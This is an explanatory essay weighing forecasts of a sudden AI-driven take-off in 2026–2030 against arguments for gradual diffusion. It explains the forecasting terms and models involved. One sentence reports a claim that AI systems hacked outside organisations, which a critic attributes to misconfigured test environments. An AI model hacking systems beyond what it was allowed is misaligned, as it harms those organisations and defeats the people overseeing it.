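# Is 2026–2030 a Technological Phase Transition? How Forecasters Judge Claims of Sudden Take-off

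## What is claimed about 2026–2030, and the terms needed to judge it

Forecasters disagree about what kind of change 2026 to 2030 will bring. Some expect a sudden transition as artificial intelligence (AI), perhaps together with several other technologies, passes decisive levels of performance or cost. Others expect AI to keep improving but to spread gradually, because firms, households and governments change slowly. A third group doubts that anyone can tell a real turning point from a pattern that people find afterwards.

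Those who expect a sudden transition tend to use terms from physics, most commonly "singularity", the point inside a black hole where the equations stop making sense. Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, traces the word's technological sense to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and to the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to build superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years. In January 2026 Elon Musk posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*.

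Two groups have made the claim in enough detail to examine. One is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation whose claim rests on AI alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They expect recursive self-improvement to follow, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that process is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, it is called an intelligence explosion.

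The other group is ARK Invest, an investment firm that specialises in new technologies and so has a financial stake in the answer. In its *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, chief futurist Brett Winton describes AI as speeding up four other "platforms": robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomics, the large-scale measurement of biological molecules. He expects real economic growth above 7% a year in the second half of the decade, after about 125 years at roughly 3%. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about ten years at 7%.

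These are different claims, and each has parts that could fail separately. Four parts cover most of what people say about the period:

1. A trend has sped up. Some measure of AI progress now rises faster than it did a few years ago.
2. The speed-up sustains itself. Better AI makes AI research faster, by enough to keep the acceleration going.
3. Several technologies cross thresholds together, within the same few years.
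4. The economy changes as abruptly as the technology does.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A new training method, for example, could speed up AI progress once, with nothing to sustain the acceleration. The AI Futures forecast doesn't depend on advances in batteries or blockchains. ARK's growth figure requires advances in other technologies as well, though Winton leaves out quantum computing and fusion power because he considers it too early for them.

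The World Economic Forum (2026) argues in *From combinations to convergence dynamics* that when technologies build on one another, several limits can shift at once, which is a reason to expect some clustering of advances. But it also warns that this kind of innovation follows no predictable schedule, which is a problem for forecasts that put dates on it.

The gap between technology and economy is the easiest to overlook. The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people often mean different things by AI "timelines". Some mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, while others mean the time until it has some effect on the physical world. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, expects enormous real-world inertia to delay full social change. He could be right even if the AI Futures Project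 is right about 2027. A forecast that needs all four parts can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

### What a phase transition is

Water cooled from 20 °C to 1 °C stays liquid. If it cools a little further, past 0 °C, it normally freezes into a solid that floats, cracks and holds its shape. Physicists call an abrupt change of this kind a phase transition. It has a control quantity (here temperature), a critical value of that quantity (0 °C at ordinary pressure) and a change of regime, which means that different rules govern the material on either side of the critical value.

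A nuclear chain reaction is not a change of phase in a material, but it has the same anatomy, and it is closer to what people have in mind when they talk about AI improving AI. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. If the reaction starts with N₀ splittings, then after *n* generations the number per generation is

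N = N₀ × kⁿ

If a reaction starts with 1,000 splittings and *k* is 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is 0.04, so the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.01, the expected number is about 21 million. The control quantity is the mass of the material, because a bigger lump of the same shape loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. The critical mass is the mass at which *k* reaches 1. For AI, the corresponding question is how much each improvement speeds up the next.

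For the comparison with a phase transition to hold, a forecaster has to name a quantity, give the value at which things change, and show that different rules apply beyond that value. The change need not be fast, even in physics. A kilogram of water at 0 °C must lose about 334 kilojoules to freeze completely, roughly as much heat as it loses in cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C, and a pond can take weeks to freeze through. AI could likewise cross a critical value in 2027 and change the economy gradually over the following thirty years.

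Many public statements supply none of the three. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declares that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", and cites a ten-day run of results in November 2026 that included a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A list of results, however impressive, isn't a quantity with a critical value. The argument over Musk's claim has the same problem, since neither Musk nor Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, named a measurement that would show the other to be wrong. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems, and Crowcroft replied that the hacking showed badly configured test environments and not a tipping point.

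Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a better test. Under its safety policy, as described in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress is "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities advance, or look set to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the automation of that research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this test, while the company writes in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. People can use data to argue about which is right. But the test doesn't identify a change of regime. Its threshold of two is a round number, and nobody has shown that progress at 2.1 times the old pace follows different rules from progress at 1.9 times.

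### Terms for jumps, bends and spread

In forecasting, a threshold is a stated level of performance, cost or reliability beyond which people expect a technology's use to change sharply. One example is the point at which an electric car costs no more than a petrol one. Such a threshold can matter a great deal without being a critical value in the physicist's sense.

A discontinuity is a single step of progress equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 15 points a year and one new model adds 150 points overnight, that step equals ten years of progress. A structural break is a date at which the rule generating the series changes. For example, the score might start rising by 30 points a year instead of 15. A series can have either without the other, and they imply quite different futures, because the old pace resumes after a discontinuity without a structural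 break.

In real data, a one-time jump can be hard to distinguish from a change in slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives an example from Anthropic's models. A plot of only the public models can be read as a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same slope before and after. Adding the models that Anthropic has kept internal makes the slope itself look steeper.

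An S-curve describes growth that is nearly exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. The standard formula is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed and t₀ is the midpoint. Take the share of households that own some device, with a ceiling of 100% and *r* = 1 per year. In successive years the share runs 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%. The yearly gain grows until the middle and shrinks after it.

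This is where "inflection point" causes trouble. In mathematics it is the point where a curve's bend reverses, which on this S-curve is the 50% mark, where growth is at its fastest and starts to slow. In everyday use it is the moment when growth speeds up. Live Science uses the term in roughly that everyday way when it describes the singularity as an inflection point beyond which nobody can predict or control technology. So "AI has reached an inflection point" means either that the boom is starting or that the steepest part is already over, depending on who is talking. (A pure exponential curve has no inflection point in the mathematical sense at all.)

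Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries once it exists. Its speed can change how much a technology adds to annual growth, even if the technology stays the same. Winton estimates that if humanoid robots went from almost no homes to 80% of homes in five years, that alone could raise growth from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. If the same total gain were spread over 25 years, it would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year.

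A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and a base rate is how often an event happened in that set. The choice of reference class can change the base rate. If 3 of 30 past technologies showed a discontinuity, the base rate is 10%. If a forecaster counts only the six most famous of the 30, and those six include all three that showed a discontinuity, the base rate is 50%.

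### Reading a logarithmic chart

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic one they stand for equal multiplications, so that 1 to 2 takes as much height as 50 to 100. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T

This is a straight line with slope 1/T, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows steady exponential growth, however large the numbers. Growth is accelerating, in the sense used here, only if the line bends upward, which means the doubling time is getting shorter.

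On an ordinary chart, steady doubling always seems to have just taken off. Fair Observer illustrates AI progress with the fable of the chessboard, which has one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so an observer at any square would be tempted to call it the turning point, even though the number of grains doubles at every step.

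The slope still matters a lot. The table follows two quantities that both start at one hour.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 10.8 hours | 64 hours |

After two years, the column that doubles every 4 months is about six times as large as the one that doubles every 7 months. Neither column shows acceleration, because each has a constant doubling time and would plot as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Acceleration would be a switch from the 7-month rate to the 4-month rate partway through (a structural break), or a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

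Upward bends also differ in strength. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves to measures of AI progress. The mildest is a straight line, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which Epoch AI labels a "singularity" model. Its formula, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), rises to infinity at the date t₀. An infinite value means the formula no longer describes anything real, though progress shortly before that date could still be extremely fast.

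### How the two main measures of AI progress work

Any single test of AI has a short useful life, because models soon score close to 100% and further progress no longer shows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, deals with this by combining many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI spells out the formula for a mathematics-only index that works on the same principle:

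probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known results. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but they can be compared through other models that were given tests from both periods. The ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

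The resulting scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A gain of ten points is therefore half the distance between those two models. Equal gains in score multiply the odds of success on a given question by equal factors, so the scores can be plotted without taking logarithms, and a straight line counts as steady progress.

The index covers only what its benchmarks test, so it doesn't measure a model's price or how many people use it, and it is weighted towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it finds is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have put the most effort into training.

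Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used it to estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate varies even more with the choice of method, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

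METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the first version. The researchers pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. They measured how long human experts need for each task, ran the AI models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released some six years later. The 1,500-fold rise amounts to between ten and eleven doublings, or one roughly every seven months.

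A model with a 50-minute horizon fails half of its 50-minute tasks, so people can't rely on it to do such jobs unsupervised. The 50 minutes is also not how long the model works. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts adds that few if any of the tasks involve dealing with other people or navigating something like a large company's internal network.

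Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons must also decide which horizon marks the ability they are predicting. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to predict when AI could replace a leading AI company's human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to that ability, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies.

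## The case for a sudden transition

The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up programmers because it argues that a sudden transition would have a single cause, the automation of programming at a leading AI company. Recursive self-improvement could then begin. After perhaps a year, the company would have AI that beats people at every kind of mental work, and could apply it to medicine, materials or robots.

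ARK Invest predicts an equally abrupt transition for a different reason. It expects AI, robots, batteries and other technologies to mature in the same few years and to make one another more useful. People often treat the two arguments as one, partly because AI is central to both, but evidence against one may not weaken the other.

### From a superhuman programmer to superintelligence

The best-known version of the single-cause argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors call themselves "highly uncertain". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events would move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

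In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the reasoning behind the most dramatic part of the scenario. They assume that a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027. This is an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer and needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total can run 30 copies for every human researcher. They then ask how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task.

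For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would need to finish it with no AI help and no extra hardware. They also estimate a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of unaided research that one week of AI-assisted research is worth.

| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
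| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The right-hand column adds up to 118 years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to get through in about 13 months. A simplified version of the sum shows how. If a stage would take humans *H* years, and the multiplier climbs from m₁ to m₂ by equal factors for equal amounts of work, then

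years taken = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the first stage, 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61 comes to 0.4 years, or about five months. The next two stages take about 3.6 and 1.9 months, so the total is roughly ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, which draws each value from a wide range, gives a slightly longer total. This estimate depends on the multiplier continuing to climb. If it stayed at 5, the same work would take nearly 24 years.

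That first multiplier of 5 already allows for large bottlenecks outside programming. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make programming about 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. If programming takes up half of a project's time, making it 100 times as fast only about doubles the speed of the project. Faster programming alone would make a project 5 times as fast only if programming took up 81% of its time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 partly by arguing that teams would reorganise their work around faster programming.

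Anthropic's experience suggests that some discount of this kind is right. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR estimates that improvement in the company's models has sped up by a factor of only 1.9.

The scenario depends on the arrival of the superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a companion forecast, estimates when that will happen, in part by extending METR's time-horizon trend. It assumes that no war, pandemic or supply disruption intervenes, and that neither governments nor the companies slow the work down.

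The AI then has to acquire research judgement as well as programming skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder already having it, or very nearly. They put 25% on a gap in judgement that developers could close with new training exercises and no extra computing power, and 30% on a gap that would take much more computing power to close. The remaining 30% covers a scientific problem that calls for new methods. These might be needed because a computer can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has an easy way to judge whether research contributed anything. They guess that human researchers would need two to 15 years to solve this problem.

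Finally, AI has to add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers other things that could slow the process, such as the time it takes to train each new model from scratch and the computing power that experiments need, and judges that none of them is decisive. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that the process would keep going. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates how much the later multipliers require. To speed research up 2,500 times, AI might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each of these would be a feat by itself, and the speed-up would need all four together.

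Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model, though the group has since moved its dates earlier.

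### From AI research to the other sciences

Superintelligence could exist in a data centre without changing much outside it, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Its case is sturdier than that of *AI 2027* in one respect, because it doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration even if developers soon stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly than now, provided that AI can stand in for human researchers.

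The argument rests on growth in the total amount of AI thinking, which Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, says is more than twentyfold a year. Suppose AI currently does 1% as much useful research as all human scientists. At twentyfold growth, it would match them in about a year and a half and do twenty times as much as they do a year later. At threefold growth, it would match them in a little over four years and do twenty times as much less than three years after that. So the conclusion still holds if growth is much slower, but the transition comes later.

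Two other conditions are harder to relax. Extra AI has to substitute for extra scientists, which it doesn't if it only does the parts of the job that are easy to automate. Extra thinking also has to produce extra discoveries. If the pace of discovery rose only with the square root of research effort, making a century's worth of discoveries in a decade would take a hundred times the present effort, rather than ten times.

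In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, examines in detail how AI could speed up biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He rejects the idea that they would transform the world within days, because cells take time to grow and experiments often have to be done in sequence.

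He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make them, which suggests they depend more on skill than on long searches. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

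This argument holds only if a shortage of talented researchers limits biology more than a shortage of experimental results does. The CRISPR example offers some support, but missed opportunities are much easier to recognise in hindsight, and Amodei does not count the ideas that looked just as promising and led nowhere. He is less confident about economic growth because it depends so much on laws, institutions and habits. He describes 20% annual growth in developing countries as a "dream scenario".

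In the 2024 essay, the idea of AI building better AI appears only in a footnote. Amodei thought it would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually set the limits. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

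Amodei sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has a commercial interest. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between his warnings and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares, whose price might rise if investors believe its products improve themselves. However, he makes that claim while asking for slower development, which would be an unusual way to promote a company. His later essays also don't overturn the limits he listed in 2024. AI could improve itself very quickly and still be held back by slow experiments, such as studies of aging in mice.

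In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI of the kind he describes could be as little as one or two years away. A period of five to ten years starting then would end between 2032 and 2038. Forethought expects only that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". On both accounts, much of the benefit of a transition that started before 2030 would come after that year.

### Several technologies maturing together

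ARK Invest sells funds that hold shares in companies working on the technologies it writes about, so it can earn fees from people who believe its forecast long before anyone can check it. It writes its annual *Big Ideas* report for investors, and in the announcement of the 2026 edition, founder Cathie Wood describes the purpose as "identifying step-function change before it becomes obvious". InvestmentNews' *Cathie Wood's ARK Invest predicts AI, other tech's great acceleration* (2026) relays the suggestion that converging technologies could be the main basis for "outsized returns".

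The forecast is that the world economy could be growing by 7.3% a year by 2030. Krasnova, writing for the investment site Oninvest, says this is more than double what the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects. WhoKnows News' *The Great Acceleration*, a hobbyist's guide to the report, gives the IMF's figure as 3.1%.

In *Five colliding technologies that might supercharge global growth*, Consol compares ARK's five platforms to atoms that crash into each other and set off a chain reaction. The underlying economic idea is that the technologies are complements. A household robot needs AI good enough to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen and a battery light enough to carry. Suppose its usefulness is the quality of the AI multiplied by the quality of the battery. Doubling either doubles the robot's usefulness, and doubling both quadruples it. Several gradual improvements can therefore combine into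 a sudden one, especially if buyers ignore the robot until it meets a minimum standard.

Because the effects multiply, a single lagging technology can also hold back products that depend on all of them. For example, a robot with superb AI would sell badly if its battery lasted only twenty minutes.

As evidence that the reinforcement has begun, ARK estimates that interactions between key technologies increased by 35% in 2025. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what ARK counts as an interaction and how much the count rises in an ordinary year. The phrase "step-function change" also fits the forecast poorly. A step function jumps once and then stays flat, which is a discontinuity, whereas sustained growth of 7.3% a year would be a structural break and would need continuing advances.

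The World Economic Forum's work on convergence supports ARK's mechanism better than its date, because it offers no schedule for such advances.

### How each argument could fail

*AI 2027* describes a sequence of steps, and its scenario stops if any one of them fails. Suppose four things have to happen: AI masters programming, it masters research, its improvements keep leading to further improvements, and it then speeds up work outside AI. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 41%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's slower route to rapid progress could still happen if only the third step failed, but their argument also fails if AI never learns to stand in for human researchers.

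ARK's forecast needs robots, batteries and its other platforms to succeed in their own right, but it doesn't need AI to automate AI research. If each of the five platforms independently had an 80% chance of maturing by 2030, the chance that all five would mature would be 33%. ARK could fairly reply that success in AI would help the others succeed. If AI still had an 80% chance, and each of the other four had a 95% chance once AI had matured, the figure would rise to 65%.

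The convergence forecast can also be partly wrong. Winton estimates that household robots alone account for about three of the 4.2 percentage points of growth that separate ARK's forecast from the IMF's. If ARK's forecast depends on robots spreading fast enough to add that much growth, a delay in robotics would remove most of the gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer an unusually clear test of their forecast. In nine out of ten runs of their simulation, a superhuman AI researcher follows the superhuman coder within about a year. If a company still depends on people to direct its research two years after it has AI that meets their definition of a superhuman coder, they were probably wrong about that stage. A missed date would be harder to interpret, because their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and Amodei is now asking the whole industry to slow down. The absence of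 superintelligence in 2030 would be only weak evidence against them, because their forecast range extends past 2100.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Amodei in 2024, make a conditional claim whose timeline starts only when AI can do a top researcher's job. They would be wrong if science then carried on at about its old pace for several years. Very little evidence can count against their claim before AI reaches that level.

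ARK's forecast can be tested because it gives a number and a year. Statisticians will publish their first estimates of 2030 world growth in 2031, and a figure near 3% would refute the forecast. A figure of 5% would be harder to interpret, because it would be more than two points below ARK's forecast but far above the average ARK gives for the past 125 years.

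## The case for gradual change

ARK's growth forecast requires robots and other new products to reach most of their users within a few years of becoming good enough. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect changes of that size to take decades. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

The word "normal" has misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they compare AI's likely importance to that of the industrial revolution. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. By their reasoning, how well a new model performs is not evidence for or against their view.

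### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require changes to organisations, habits and laws. In later versions, Narayanan calls the last stage "adaptation".

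Narayanan applied the scheme to software in a July 2026 talk, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Language models came first, then coding agents, which are products that let a model write and test programs. Programmers then had to learn which work to give the agents and how to supervise it. In the last stage, firms might reorganise, for instance by writing their own software instead of buying it. He thinks this stage has barely begun, even in software, and will take decades.

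Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and one limit on innovation is reliability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds 70% of the time. A firm can give it the tasks it does well and keep the rest if it always succeeds at the same 70%, but if it might fail at any task on any attempt, someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguishes the two cases. In the team's own tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

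Adoption depends on how quickly people learn. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but almost a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Technology spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The original essay describes a tool that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

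Elsewhere, the main limit is reorganisation. Narayanan's chief example is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they delivered power wherever they needed it, rearranged the building around the assembly line, and changed how they hired and trained workers. He says that took 40 years.

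Faster invention might matter little if the later stages are slow. Suppose a technology needs two years of invention, three of product development, five of learning by users and 20 of reorganisation. If AI made the invention instantaneous, the whole process would take 28 years instead of 30. (The numbers are made up, and real stages overlap.) Narayanan and Kapoor pay little attention to recursive self-improvement, which is central to *AI 2027*, because they think the limits on AI's effects lie mostly outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them.

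Unlike electricity, AI doesn't require anyone to rewire a building. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it has had a bigger effect on how the change feels, because people now have to decide about each new tool as soon as it appears.

### How the unimproved tasks limit output

Economists have used "weak-link" models to argue that the tasks that haven't improved can limit how much AI adds to productivity. A restaurant with an infinitely fast cook, for example, still has to seat its guests, take their orders and wait for them to eat. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version of this idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to later work by Charles Jones and others.

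The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, economists call the tasks complements. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of all tasks *A* times as productive, that the other tasks stay as they were, and that no workers or machines move between tasks. If output was 1 at the start, it becomes

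Y = [s × A^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

If a share s of tasks becomes A times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/A), a formula computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Even if half of all tasks become infinitely productive, output only doubles, because s/A falls to zero and leaves 1/(1 − s), which is 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland discount the benefit of faster programming for the same reason.

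The result changes a great deal with σ. The table shows output as a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Half of tasks 100 times as productive | Half of tasks infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = A^s, so output has no ceiling. When σ is above 1, people can largely replace the stagnant tasks with more of the improved ones.

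Any single value for the elasticity between tasks is unreliable. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a study by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. The elasticity between tasks is a different quantity, but if it fell in the same range, the ceiling on output after perfecting half the tasks could be anywhere from 1.8 to about 100 times the old level.

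The result also depends on the assumption that nothing moves between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and all the workers from the automated half move to the other half, doubling its labour, output rises fourfold instead of twofold. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, the bottleneck is also weaker when workers can switch tasks without friction than when they switch slowly.

Even a firm ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast output can reach it. If output doubles over 40 years, that adds about 1.7% a year, which would be hard to call a transition of any kind. Doubling over five years would mean growth of about 15% a year, twice what ARK forecasts, though that rate would not last. So the weak-link argument can't establish gradual change without another reason to think automation will spread slowly, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's slow stages.

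### The reply that the bottlenecks will move

The formula holds the share of automated tasks fixed, but those who expect a sudden transition think it will keep rising. With σ = 0.5, output doubles each time the share of tasks not yet automated halves, so automating half of all tasks doubles output, automating three-quarters quadruples it, and automating seven-eighths raises it eightfold. If the share not yet automated halved every ten years, output would grow by about 7% a year for as long as this continued.

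Complementarity may even help automation spread. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which machines improve at a task as they accumulate data on it. In the model, when tasks are complements, investment favours those that lack data, and automation keeps extending to new ones. Investment may instead concentrate on a few tasks that machines already do well if tasks are close substitutes. The model gives a reason to expect weak links to attract effort, but it doesn't estimate how many years each would take to fix, and the law may reserve some of these tasks for people.

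Adoption might also speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, the first being that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. An AI that could learn a firm's procedures as a new employee does would need much less of the integration work that delays adoption today. It could also help plan the firm's reorganisation. It would have less influence over how long a legislature takes to change a licensing rule.

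### What the two camps agree on

The main conclusion of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is that whether the bottlenecks move depends largely on what kind of AI arrives. Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published the article in Asterisk in November 2025 with Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

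Their first two points of agreement concern "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they can do, but faster and more cheaply. Before strong AGI, both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move to another, and something else becomes the bottleneck. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it would also be better than people at moving to the new task. Both camps agree that if someone builds and deploys such a system within a decade, its effects will not be those of a normal technology.

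Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can produce strong AGI by itself, because building it will require feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts that strong AGI will follow the automation of AI research. Its authors' median dates at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The two camps also agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, because unusual errors are hard to eliminate. They expected the world of early 2029 to look "basically like it does today". They also agreed on many policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

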